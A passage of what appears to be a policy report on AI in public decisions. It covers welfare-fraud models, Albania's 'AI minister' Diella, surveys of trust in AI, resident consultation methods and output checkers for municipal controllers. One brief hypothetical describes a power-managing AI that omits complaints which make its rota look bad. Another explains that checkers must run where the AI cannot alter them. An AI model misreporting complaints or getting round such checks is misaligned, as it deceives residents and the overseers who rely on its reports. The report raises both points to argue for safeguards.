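In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration, and the government resigned the following month. The committee focused mainly on the law and its enforcement, so its findings don't show how much of the harm came from the model. Removing nationality from the inputs would have made the selection less discriminatory, but families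 selected for any other reason would still have faced the same penalty. Officials would have discovered that flaw if they had reviewed a few repayment orders and asked whether each was in proportion to the mistake.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw. The city consulted outside experts and benefit recipients, tested the model for bias and excluded nationality, gender and age from its inputs.

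Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and history of benefit claims. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that largely adds up separate contributions:

score = f₁(assets) + f₂(past claims) + …

Each function f is a curve learned from past cases, so an official can see how much each characteristic raised a score, which the Dutch tax officials could not do.

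The first version still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, because other characteristics can partly indicate nationality. The developers responded by reweighting the training data. For example, suppose past investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 cases involving migrants and 40 of 100 involving other applicants. If each problem case is weighted by 0.83 for migrants and 1.25 for other applicants, each group's problem cases count as about 50. The weights are swapped for cases without problems, so the model learns from data in which both groups have the same rate of problems.

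This correction reduced the bias in tests on past data. When the city piloted the model on real applications for three months in 2023, the bias returned in a different direction, and Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

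The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old records, so the reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that no longer held. The result may also have been due to chance, since small pilots measure bias imprecisely. For example, a model might wrongly flag 30 of 300 men (10%) and 42 of 300 women (14%). A gap at least that large would arise about 13% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. A city can reduce this uncertainty with a longer pilot, but that exposes more applicants to a model that may be unfair.

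People drew different lessons from the project's end. One is that the safeguards worked, since the city set requirements for the model, tested it and stopped when it fell short. The harm was probably much smaller than in the other two welfare cases, though an unnecessary investigation still burdens the applicant. Another lesson, closer to the view of the city's Participation Council, is that Amsterdam should never have built the model. The council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, objected to treating applicants as potential cheats, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that objection.

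A third reading is that Amsterdam gave up too early on a method it could inspect and improve. Without Smart Check, caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and they may have biases of their own. The pilot's results support the decision to stop using that version, but they can't show whether a later one would have done better than the caseworkers, or whether the city should look for fraud in this way at all.

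### Diella's title and its work

The Albanian government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, its online portal for public services. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. According to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025), he said Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. That would have given Diella authority to decide individual cases, each involving public money.

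The legal documents gave Diella no such power. Two presidential decrees that month made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril pointed out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government and that nobody had published details of how it would handle tenders.

Later reports describe a much smaller role. *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* (Alfapress), which relays a January 2026 New York Times article, says that Diella helped people apply for government services and would soon be able to summarise companies' bids. A month later, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was still a chatbot. IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu there was no public evidence that it made decisions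 on its own. In the same month, Diella won a government innovation award at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries.

Little had changed by the first anniversary of the announcement. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) describes the project as still in development and cites a finding by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that its role in tenders was unclear.

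On 17 November 2026, Rama said that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of his speech, published by the Media and Information Agency, says that humans will still make the decisions. Diella is to give each business a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect documents. Rama also said that Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an earlier page from the same agency, gives the autumn of the following year as the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement.

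In the speech, Rama gave figures that could serve as a baseline for judging Diella later. He said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania made this progress without an AI system awarding contracts. But the figures don't rule out corruption, because companies that collude can submit bids they intend to lose.

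None of these reports identifies a company that lost a contract because of a decision by Diella, but the actor Anila Bisha claims that the project harmed her. According to Shehu, Bisha says she agreed to the use of her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, and that nobody told her they would also be used for a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages, and the government says her claim has no basis.

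Diella has so far had authority in name only, so its case provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system can award contracts fairly. Reporters exposed the gap between its title and its role within weeks by comparing the announcement with the decrees. A public register of what Diella could do and which official signed each award would have made the gap clear from the start.

### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

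AKSHI, the state agency that created Diella, also runs Albania's digital infrastructure and buys technology for it. In December 2025, a court ordered precautionary measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. Tirana Times reports measures against eight people, including the director and deputy director. Prosecutors suspect those two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically rigged the agency's tenders.

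The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, later examined the case. According to bne IntelliNews' summary of its findings, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, the alleged bribes included cash hidden in wine boxes, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. A second summary, 24 Orë's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, states that no court had convicted anyone and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color also reports no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself.

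The allegations bear on whether the public can trust AKSHI to run Diella, though they do not show that Diella itself is corrupt. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes Rama as arguing that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, but the people who maintain it may have friends and fear reprisals. Kayser-Bril argues that software nobody can audit could make corruption safer, because someone could alter the code or the training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. This is a risk, not a known case in Albania. An independent body could reduce it by keeping its own copy of the software and running past bids through it to check that the rankings match.

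### Who answers for an AI system's decisions

Soon after Diella's appointment, the Albanian opposition asked whom the police would arrest if it made a mistake or enabled fraud. Digi24 quotes the suggestion that they might arrest the programmer. Rama replied that Diella would process data and that the government was not delegating final decisions to it.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the two decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that the decrees applied only to the prime minister and did not set the kind of general rules it could review. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*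 (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

The court held that Diella is a software platform without legal personality, neither a minister nor a ministry, so the use of AI cannot create, extend or transfer a public power. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) explains that responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official or body that holds the legal power. The court also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data. These were general remarks in a case the court dismissed, so they have yet to be applied to a disputed contract.

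Under this reasoning, the official who signs a contract is legally responsible for it even if Diella recommended the winner, but may be unable to judge the recommendation. A Dutch tax official who saw only a high risk score had little basis for disagreeing with it. In the example city, an engineer with 30 seconds to approve a rota of power cuts would be in a similar position. The engineer would need to see the reasons for the rota, have time to compare it with an alternative and be able to reject it without penalty.

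An official may also be unaware that the software is faulty. If a developer secretly changed the example city's system to favour one repair contractor, blaming the engineer who approved the contract would not be enough. The city would need records of who changed the code, who approved the change and which decisions it affected, so that it could hold the developer and the supplier responsible for their part.

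In November 2026, Rama announced a second AI system for Albania's procurement, called Gjoni, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. He promised that the process would be "manually auditable", which he acknowledged differed from what the government had said at first. Losing bidders would be able to go through every page.

How much protection open files give depends on who checks them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tenders have been rigged. Auditors who choose 50 at random have only about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Losing bidders are better placed, because they know their own offers and have a reason to look closely, but they must be able to complain safely. 24 Orë reports that in August 2025 people using a police siren and a false uniform abducted a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI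 tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group accused of rigging those tenders organised the abduction. If they are right, people who use open files will need protection.

### Failures of understanding and failures of goals

To tell whether a system misunderstood people or its operators gave it the wrong goal, a council can ask whether the harm would still have happened if the system had known all the relevant facts. With accurate fortnightly earnings, the Robodebt software would not have produced the false debts, so in a narrow sense it failed to understand people's circumstances. But it could not detect that its information was incomplete, and better data would not have changed officials' willingness to claim money without proof. They chose the averaging rule, made recipients disprove the results and continued after warnings.

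Perfect information would have helped less in the Dutch case. A model that identified every incorrect application without using nationality would have ended the discriminatory selection, but it would also have sent more families with small mistakes to officials who might then reclaim the whole allowance. Greater accuracy could therefore have increased the harm, just as a more capable controller does more damage when its reward leaves something out.

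Smart Check's uneven errors and weak predictions were failures of the model, while the Participation Council objected to the project's goal. Diella has made no known decision on a tender, so there is no decision to classify in either way yet. For now, the case raises questions only about the people who announced Diella's powers before anyone had built the system to exercise them.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the example city's system cuts power to a household with a home ventilator because its records are out of date, the city should correct the records and let residents report errors. If the records list the ventilator but the system's target gives it no weight, the council has to change the target. An appeal process that only checks whether the system followed its rules would catch the first mistake but not the second.

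### How often such systems fail

These four cases were chosen because something went wrong or because a government made an unusual claim, so they can't show how often automated authority fails. Calculating a failure rate would require counting comparable systems and their failures, and nobody has a complete count of either. Three failures among 30 systems would be a rate of 10%, and three among 3,000 would be 0.1%. If only one failure in five became known, the true rates would be five times as high.

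The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Robodebt sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people, who could compare their letters, go to a tribunal and talk to journalists. A household in Harbour that waits slightly longer at every red light receives no letter and may never learn that software set the timings. Failures that spread small losses over many people are therefore probably under-reported. Systems that work well are under-reported too, because journalists rarely cover benefit payments that are accurate.

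The technology also differs. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, and the two Dutch models scored applications for people to check. None was a language model agent, so their records are a poor guide to how often such an agent would misjudge residents. The cases are more informative about institutions, because officials can ignore a legal warning or a tribunal ruling whatever software they use.

A city could begin to measure how often its automated systems fail by keeping a register of them all, including those that cause no complaints. Each year, independent reviewers could rework a random sample of each system's decisions from the original evidence. If 12 of 400 randomly chosen decisions were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about 1.7 percentage points.

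## Asking residents what they want and whether they trust AI

Reviewers who check a sample of an AI system's decisions need a standard to check them against. Residents can help set that standard by saying what they want from a service. Large surveys often ask instead whether people trust AI, and the answers can't serve as the standard.

### How many people trust AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran online between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,000 people in each country. In most countries the sample matched the adult population in age, gender and region.

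Each respondent read about one use of AI, chosen at random from four, and said how willing they were to trust it:

| Use of AI | Willing to trust it |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 52% |
| AI in general | 45% |
| Generative AI, such as chatbots | 44% |
| Hiring and promotion | 42% |

Overall, 46% were willing, 35% unwilling and 19% neither. None of the four uses involves a public decision. As described, the healthcare and hiring systems also only advise doctors and managers, who make their own decisions. A person's willingness to trust AI to help a doctor doesn't show whether they think it should choose which district loses power.

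### How much authority people would give it

The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, asked more directly about public decisions. It runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which participants also read and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. Its questions roughly match three of the four levels of authority:

| Level of authority | What CIP asked about | Result |
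|---|---|---|
| Advise | The best way to handle community decisions | 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide |
| Decide cases | An AI that quickly applies existing rules, or a longer meeting in person | 33.0% preferred the AI |
| Decide cases | Setting a criminal sentence, if AI were more accurate than humans | 70.6% said AI should never do this |
| Set targets | Deciding the rules everyone lives under, if AI were more accurate | 65.8% said AI should never do this |

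None of the levels covers an AI system that runs a service to meet targets that officials set, as most AI traffic systems do. CIP's results therefore don't show whether people would accept an AI system running the traffic signals or the pumps.

Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, but only 8.4% wanted another person to, which suggests that people object partly to having anyone else decide for them. The wording also matters, because the 3.7% includes only people who liked that option best, and others might tolerate it. When CIP asked about the rules everyone lives under, about a third of participants did not say "never".

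Many people doubt their representatives' judgement but don't want an AI to decide instead. In the same round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Even if everyone who wanted an AI to decide was among them, about nine in ten of them preferred some other arrangement. At least 45% of every demographic group endorsed one explanation, that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

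Earlier rounds gave similar results. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, reports that 37% thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives and 58% trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. CIP's *Democracy and AI* instead reports that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than local representatives, probably because someone attached the number to the wrong question. A council that quoted that version would greatly overstate public support for automated decisions.

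The 2025 rounds also found that 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. This matters to a city because it would probably buy its system from a company and depend on that company for repairs and updates.

CIP recruited the ninth round through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and they were more urban and more active online than the general population. CIP says the survey is not a nationally representative poll. The gap between 49.7% and 3.7% is wide enough that the order would probably be the same in a more representative sample, but a council shouldn't treat either figure as an estimate for its own city.

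### Why trust surveys do not measure trustworthiness

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 79% of people in Nigeria were willing to trust AI, compared with 25% in Finland. Many of the best-known AI products are available in both countries. They may work better in some languages than others, but that is unlikely to explain a 54-point gap, so much of it must come from the people and their circumstances.

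Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether AI systems are trustworthy, and 58% of people said yes. More people had confidence in the systems' technical ability (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%). These answers only show what people believe about trustworthiness, since someone can think a flood-warning system is accurate without having checked its warnings against actual floods.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In the 17 countries that the researchers had surveyed before, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while language models became more capable. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had learned more about AI's limits by using it. If so, their trust may have come closer to matching how trustworthy the systems were. But alarming news stories could have produced the same fall, and researchers can't separate the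 two causes with this survey.

People may also rely on AI without knowing it. Over a third of respondents didn't know that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI, so their answers about trust may leave out systems they use every day.

A trust survey can still help a council find out whether residents will accept a system and where to look for problems. If trust in the power rota fell in Harbour but not in Hill, the council should compare the two districts' outage records, because the survey alone would not show whether the system had treated Harbour worse.

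### What residents of Montréal wanted from their streets

A city has to find out what residents want before it can judge a system by their wishes. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two studies with residents and community organisations in Montréal, and proposes a way for cities to govern AI when residents disagree.

The first study, Street Review, began with interviews in which 28 people described what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming. They gave more than 600 descriptions, which the researchers grouped into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people in three focus groups then looked at pictures of 20 streets. Each person scored the streets alone, then each group discussed them and agreed on a score.

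During the discussions, some participants noticed different details, changed their minds about what a criterion meant or revised their ratings, so the group scores were not simply averages of the individual ones. A city would therefore get different standards from a questionnaire than from a discussion, even with the same people and streets.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), the doctoral thesis that includes these studies, reports that people agreed more about features they could see in a picture than about social qualities such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but not on others.

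The criteria also measured different things. Scores for practicality and aesthetics had a correlation of −0.05, so a street's practicality gave almost no indication of whether people found it attractive. If a city averaged the two scores, a practical but ugly street could score the same as an attractive but impractical one, and the average would hide the choice about which quality matters more.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings from pictures. It scored each picture on the four criteria, once for each of six groups of residents and once for everyone together, giving 28 scores per picture. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the ratings of pictures it had not been trained on. The researchers used the model to score 45,000 street images from across the city.

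The ratings came from only 12 people, so the model may predict their ratings accurately and still be wrong about other members of their groups. If nobody belonged to more than one of the six groups, each group had an average of two raters. The model also can't detect harassment or heavy policing, which may not be visible in a picture but can make a street unwelcoming. Mushkani warns against treating the maps as authoritative and rules out using them for enforcement or decisions about individuals.

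The second study concerned artificial pictures of public spaces, of the kind planners might show at a consultation. Participants compared pairs of pictures on criteria such as comfort and safety, and the researchers used their choices to adjust an image generator. At a later workshop, 25 residents compared the adjusted generator with the original:

| Choice | Number | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
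| Adjusted generator | 700 | 33.3% |
| Original generator | 300 | 14.3% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52.4% |

In most comparisons, residents chose neither version. When they did choose, they preferred the adjusted version 70% of the time, but reporting that figure alone would have hidden the neutral answers. Neutral answers were more common when the pictures looked alike, the description behind them was vague or the criterion depended on something the pictures didn't show. Some may also have come from tired participants. Mushkani argues that when many answers are neutral, a city should seek other evidence instead of continuing to adjust the model.

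The pictures also revealed a disagreement about what safety means. When the description mentioned safety, the generator sometimes added police or security guards. That might reassure some residents but make people who are often stopped by the police feel less safe. A system that had learned only that residents want "safety" would have no basis for choosing between these views.

### A register of values

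Mushkani proposes that cities keep a value register, a public record of the criteria for judging a system. The register would label each criterion suitable as a benchmark, contested, or beyond what the system's data can show. It would also state which groups need separate results, when officials may combine scores, and which uses are forbidden. Each version would have a number and a review date so that anyone could see what had changed.

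Mushkani designed the register for systems that score streets or generate planning images. For power cuts in the example city, it might include these entries:

| Criterion | Label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No household with a home ventilator loses power | Benchmark | Reviewers count every breach |
| The cuts are shared fairly among districts | Contested | The city publishes hours for each district, and the council chooses the rule |
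| People feel safe outdoors during a cut | Beyond the meter data | The city asks residents |

A standing group of residents, which Mushkani calls a deliberative cell, would update the register. It would also log disagreements, recording the main positions, the evidence for each and the points that remained unsettled. A council committee would approve any new use of the system, and residents could start a review by complaining or appealing.

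In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a register could have required officials to compare error rates between Dutch and foreign applicants, though a register can't make anyone act on the results.

### Who can pause the system

Mushkani therefore adds rules for pausing a system and rolling it back to an earlier version. Reasons for a pause include a cluster of complaints, a change in the data, worsening results and use beyond the approved purpose. A memo would set out the evidence, the version to restore, any earlier outputs that need correcting and the work required before the system could restart. Supplier contracts would have to give the city access to logs and set terms in advance for pausing the system and rolling it back.

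The deliberative cell can only recommend a pause, which could be a serious weakness. The people who first found the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme had no power to stop it either. A council could give the recommendation more force by making the pause automatic after 48 hours unless councillors vote in public to continue.

Pausing is also harder for a power system than for a map. Officials can take a misleading map off a website and continue their work, but if they pause the AI system that schedules power cuts, somebody still has to decide which districts lose power. The example city would need an approved rota that works without the AI system, and engineers who have practised using that rota. Rollback also can't undo past harm, such as medicine that spoiled in a warm refrigerator.

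No city has yet tested the whole scheme. Mushkani lists open questions, such as whether deliberative cells would remain representative and whether anyone would use the power to pause. The scheme also depends on a council willing to pay for it and share authority. Without such a council, officials could complete all the required forms and still ignore what residents said.

### Who takes part

The Montréal studies involved a few dozen people, while a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, drew about 8,000. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for any differences between the people who take part and those who don't.

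Suppose a fifth of the example city's residents live in poor districts such as Harbour, where 80% want every district to have equal hours without power. Elsewhere 45% want this, so support across the whole city is 52%. If only 4% of the people who take part in the consultation come from the poor districts, measured support will be 46%, and equal hours will wrongly appear to be a minority preference. With 8,000 participants, the usual margin of error would be about one percentage point, so the wrong result would look precise.

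The city could correct this by giving more weight to answers from the poor districts. Each of those 320 answers would count five times, and each of the others about 0.83 times, which would bring the result back to 52%. But this works only if the 320 people think like their neighbours who didn't take part. People who work nights or don't speak the main language may be missing from the answers in every district.

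A better remedy is to invite a random sample of residents and make it easy for them to accept. The Montréal researchers paid participants, accommodated people with disabilities and recruited through community organisations. Such organisations can reach people who would ignore a public notice, but their contacts aren't a random sample of residents either.

Low turnout may also reflect a reasonable judgement that a consultation will achieve little. In CIP's ninth round, 48.7% of participants said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. The council might solve that problem by publishing a rule about what it must do with the results and then following it, but not by shortening the form.

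### Whether a model can fill in for missing residents

A council might try to avoid these difficulties by asking a language model what the missing residents would say. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested a version of this idea with participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget.

The researchers gave three language models 24 budgeting problems, each with 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and $400,000 or $500,000 to spend. In one version the models received the votes as numbers, and in another as ordinary sentences. In a third, they received only each voter's age, sex and education, and had to infer what the voters wanted.

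Damle and Faltings compared the models' choices with those of a simple program. The program works out the votes per dollar for each project, funds the project with the highest figure and continues down the list for as long as the money allows. A model's score is the total support for the projects it funds, divided by the total for the program's projects. For example, take a budget of 100 and these three projects:

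| Project | Cost | Votes | Votes per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benches | 20 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Bus shelters | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Sports court | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |

The program funds the benches and bus shelters, which received 90 votes in total. A model that funds only the sports court scores 60/90, or 0.67.

The actual results were surprisingly similar with and without votes:

| What the models received | Average score, all models and prompts | Qwen2.5-72B, told to optimise |
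|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Votes as sentences | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| No votes | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer a community's preferences. But the averages may be similar mainly because the models used the votes badly. In one case, a model with access to the votes spent only $137,000 of its $500,000. Qwen2.5-72B used the numbers better when told to optimise, and it then did better with votes than without them. On average, 20% to 28% of the models' answers also exceeded the budget or broke the required format.

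A model can score fairly well without learning anything about voters by choosing cheap projects, which leave money for others. In a sample budget from Damle and Faltings, the three most popular of the ten projects were also the three cheapest, so a rule that funded the cheapest projects first would have chosen all three. The main results don't compare the models with such a rule or with random choice, so they don't show how much the models inferred from voters' characteristics.

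A more direct test compared the projects that models predicted would be popular with those that were. For the top half of the projects, the overlap was between 58% and 60% with one of the prompts. Two random lists of half the projects would overlap by 50% on average, so the models seem to have done only slightly better than chance. For the top three-quarters, the overlap ranged from 49% to 73% across models and prompts, below the 75% average for random lists of that length. These comparisons with chance are rough because they assume that the models' lists were as long as the real ones.

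The study also can't show whether models understand local wishes, because the voters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the experiment wasn't tied to one place. A model couldn't infer from a voter's age and education that the underpass on her way home floods.

A council that checks a model's predictions only against citywide totals can miss large errors about a minority. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of every group supports a plan. Real support is 61% among the majority but 20% among a minority that makes up 5% of the city. Citywide support is then about 59%, so the model is wrong by only one percentage point overall but by 40 points for the minority.

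Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, says the organisation is building tests of how well language models predict the answers of specific demographic groups, with Global Dialogues as the reference. Such tests could reveal errors of this kind, but they can't cover people who are also missing from the reference survey. A city that wanted to use predictions would need to survey a sample of its residents, withhold their answers from the model and compare them with its predictions for each district and group. It would also need to test the model on new local questions, because accuracy on familiar national questions could come from published polls in the training data.

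Models that play residents in simulated towns have shown less disagreement than real people and different spending habits. Predictions of what residents want may still help a council draft questions or notice a group it has forgotten to invite. They shouldn't count as votes, because they only reflect what the model has inferred about people like the residents. Residents themselves can object to a decision and explain what the council has missed.

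### Who frames the question

The organiser of a consultation can influence the result by choosing the options. If the council asks residents to choose between equal rotation and least economic loss, nobody can vote to exempt hospitals. In the Montréal studies, the researchers derived the criteria from residents' descriptions, so residents influenced the questions as well as the answers. The researchers still decided how to group more than 600 descriptions under four headings, but they kept a record that others could check.

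AI could let many more people answer in their own words. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, an account of a workshop on AI and democracy, mentions a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people and followed up on what they raised. Some workshop participants warned that the moderator has considerable power because it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers.

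That power would be especially troubling if the same system ran the service. A language model that managed the example city's power supply and also summarised complaints about it could leave out the complaints that made its rota look bad. An ordinary error or a flawed goal could cause this. The city should use a separate system for consultations and keep the original answers. People should then check a random sample of them against the summary for views that were left out or misreported.

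### When wishes conflict with interests or with one another

Even a perfectly fair consultation would collect residents' wishes, which can differ from their interests. Residents might vote for lower water charges without knowing that the pipes need urgent repair. Better information can help. In CIP's ninth round, 77.2% of participants said they would be more likely to take part if they received a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household.

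Such a report could also make people think only of themselves. If a family in Hill read that the least-loss plan would spare them every power cut, they might support it without learning that Harbour would lose power every time. The report would need to show the effects on other districts too. Discussion can also make people aware of those effects, but someone who changes their mind afterwards may have learned something or may have given in to the loudest person in the room. This is one reason to record individual ratings before the discussion starts.

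Some interests should not depend on winning a vote. People who use ventilators at home are a small minority, and a popular plan could endanger them. The council could set minimum protections based on medical evidence and legal duties, then ask residents to choose among the plans that meet them. Residents could still challenge those minimums, but a simple majority in one consultation would not be enough to remove them.

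Other disagreements will remain after everyone has the facts. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule for combining rankings, and a value register doesn't change that. Mushkani proposes keeping such disagreements visible and open to challenge. The city can do this for a map of streets by publishing separate scores for each group. In a power shortage, however, it has to choose one rota, even if Harbour and Hill both have good reasons for their views. The council would have to vote, record its reasons and the expected hours without power in each district, and set a date to vote again.

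## How a city could decide how much authority to grant

A council that has voted on a rule for the power cuts still has to decide how much of the work to hand to software. In MeriTalk's *With Agentic AI, Agencies Ask, ‘Can It, Should It, May It?’*, Jennifer Franks of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, says an AI agent's autonomy should match the consequences of its actions. Those consequences depend partly on the systems around the agent. If separate equipment blocks the most dangerous commands, a mistake can do less damage, and the council needs less proof that the agent understands residents before letting it act.

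### Limits the system cannot change

A checker, a filter of the kind Melo and colleagues suggest, is a small program between the controller and the equipment that passes each proposed action or replaces it with a safer one. Suppose the example city's controller can lower the night-time pressure in one water main to reduce leaks. The highest taps on that main are 24 metres above the street. Water loses about 1 bar of pressure for every 10 metres it climbs, so it loses 2.4 bar reaching them. Pipe friction takes another 0.3 bar and a usable flow needs 0.5 bar at the tap, so the main needs at least 3.2 bar.

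The engineers give the checker three rules. The pressure must stay at or above 3.2 bar. It must not change by more than 0.3 bar in 15 minutes, because sudden changes can burst pipes. The sensor readings behind a proposal must be less than five minutes old. For each proposal, the checker then does the following:

1. It confirms that the readings are recent. If they aren't, it ignores the proposal and moves the pressure back towards the ordinary setting of 4 bar.
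2. It compares the proposal with the 3.2 bar minimum and with the last setting.
3. It sends the proposal to the pumps if it meets both limits, or the nearest permitted setting if it doesn't.
4. It records the proposal, the setting it sent and the reason for any difference, and alerts an engineer whenever it steps in.

Starting from 4 bar, one night might go like this:

| Time | Proposed pressure | Problem | Pressure sent to the pumps |
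|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 3.8 bar | None | 3.8 bar |
| 01:15 | 3.3 bar | Drop of 0.5 bar | 3.5 bar |
| 01:30 | 3.0 bar | Below the minimum | 3.2 bar |
| 01:45 | 3.2 bar | Readings 20 minutes old | 3.5 bar |

At 01:45 the checker can't return the pressure to 4 bar all at once, because that would break the rule on sudden changes, so engineers have to design the fallback as carefully as the limits.

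The checker depends on accurate sensors and on pumps that have electricity. It must also run on a computer that the AI system can't alter, because otherwise its rules are just instructions that the system could ignore. A controller rewarded for reducing leaks will keep setting the pressure as low as the checker allows, so the minimum may become the usual pressure at night. The council should therefore choose a minimum that residents can live with all year.

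### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres were an early large-scale example. In 2016 Google's sister company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which human operators reviewed and applied. DeepMind announced in the blog post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly.

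Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against a list of safety constraints the operators had written. It then sent its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate list. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the equipment would go back to its ordinary rules. The engineers also kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, which gave up some savings for safety.

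DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% after nine months. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a controller can be useful inside tight limits. Google had an easier problem than a city, though. It paid for the electricity and would also have paid for overheated computers, so it didn't have to choose between people with conflicting interests.

### Proofs about outcomes

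A rule such as "never below 3.2 bar" concerns the controller's commands, but residents care about what comes out of the tap. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove things about outcomes. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about. For the water main, it would cover pipes, pumps and demand.
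- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. The city might require that, on any night, the chance of a home losing water for over an hour is below one in 10,000.
- A **verifier** checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that other people can audit.

The AI system itself can be impossible to interpret, because the proof can be about its outputs, but the world model is harder to leave opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that learned from data and can't be inspected ranks near the bottom, and models that human experts have fully audited rank higher. Water engineers understand pipes well enough to write much of such a model by hand. They can't predict when each resident will run a bath, but the model can allow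 any demand up to some maximum. The verifier then has to show that the pressure holds at every demand in that range.

A proof is only as good as its model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 97% for one day but only 42% for 30 days. The true probability may be higher, but the proof can't establish that.

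For autonomous vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add software that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold and takes a backup action if they don't. In the example city, a burst main would make the pressure model wrong, so the software would switch the pumps to the ordinary schedule and alert an engineer.

### Who decides what the proof should guarantee

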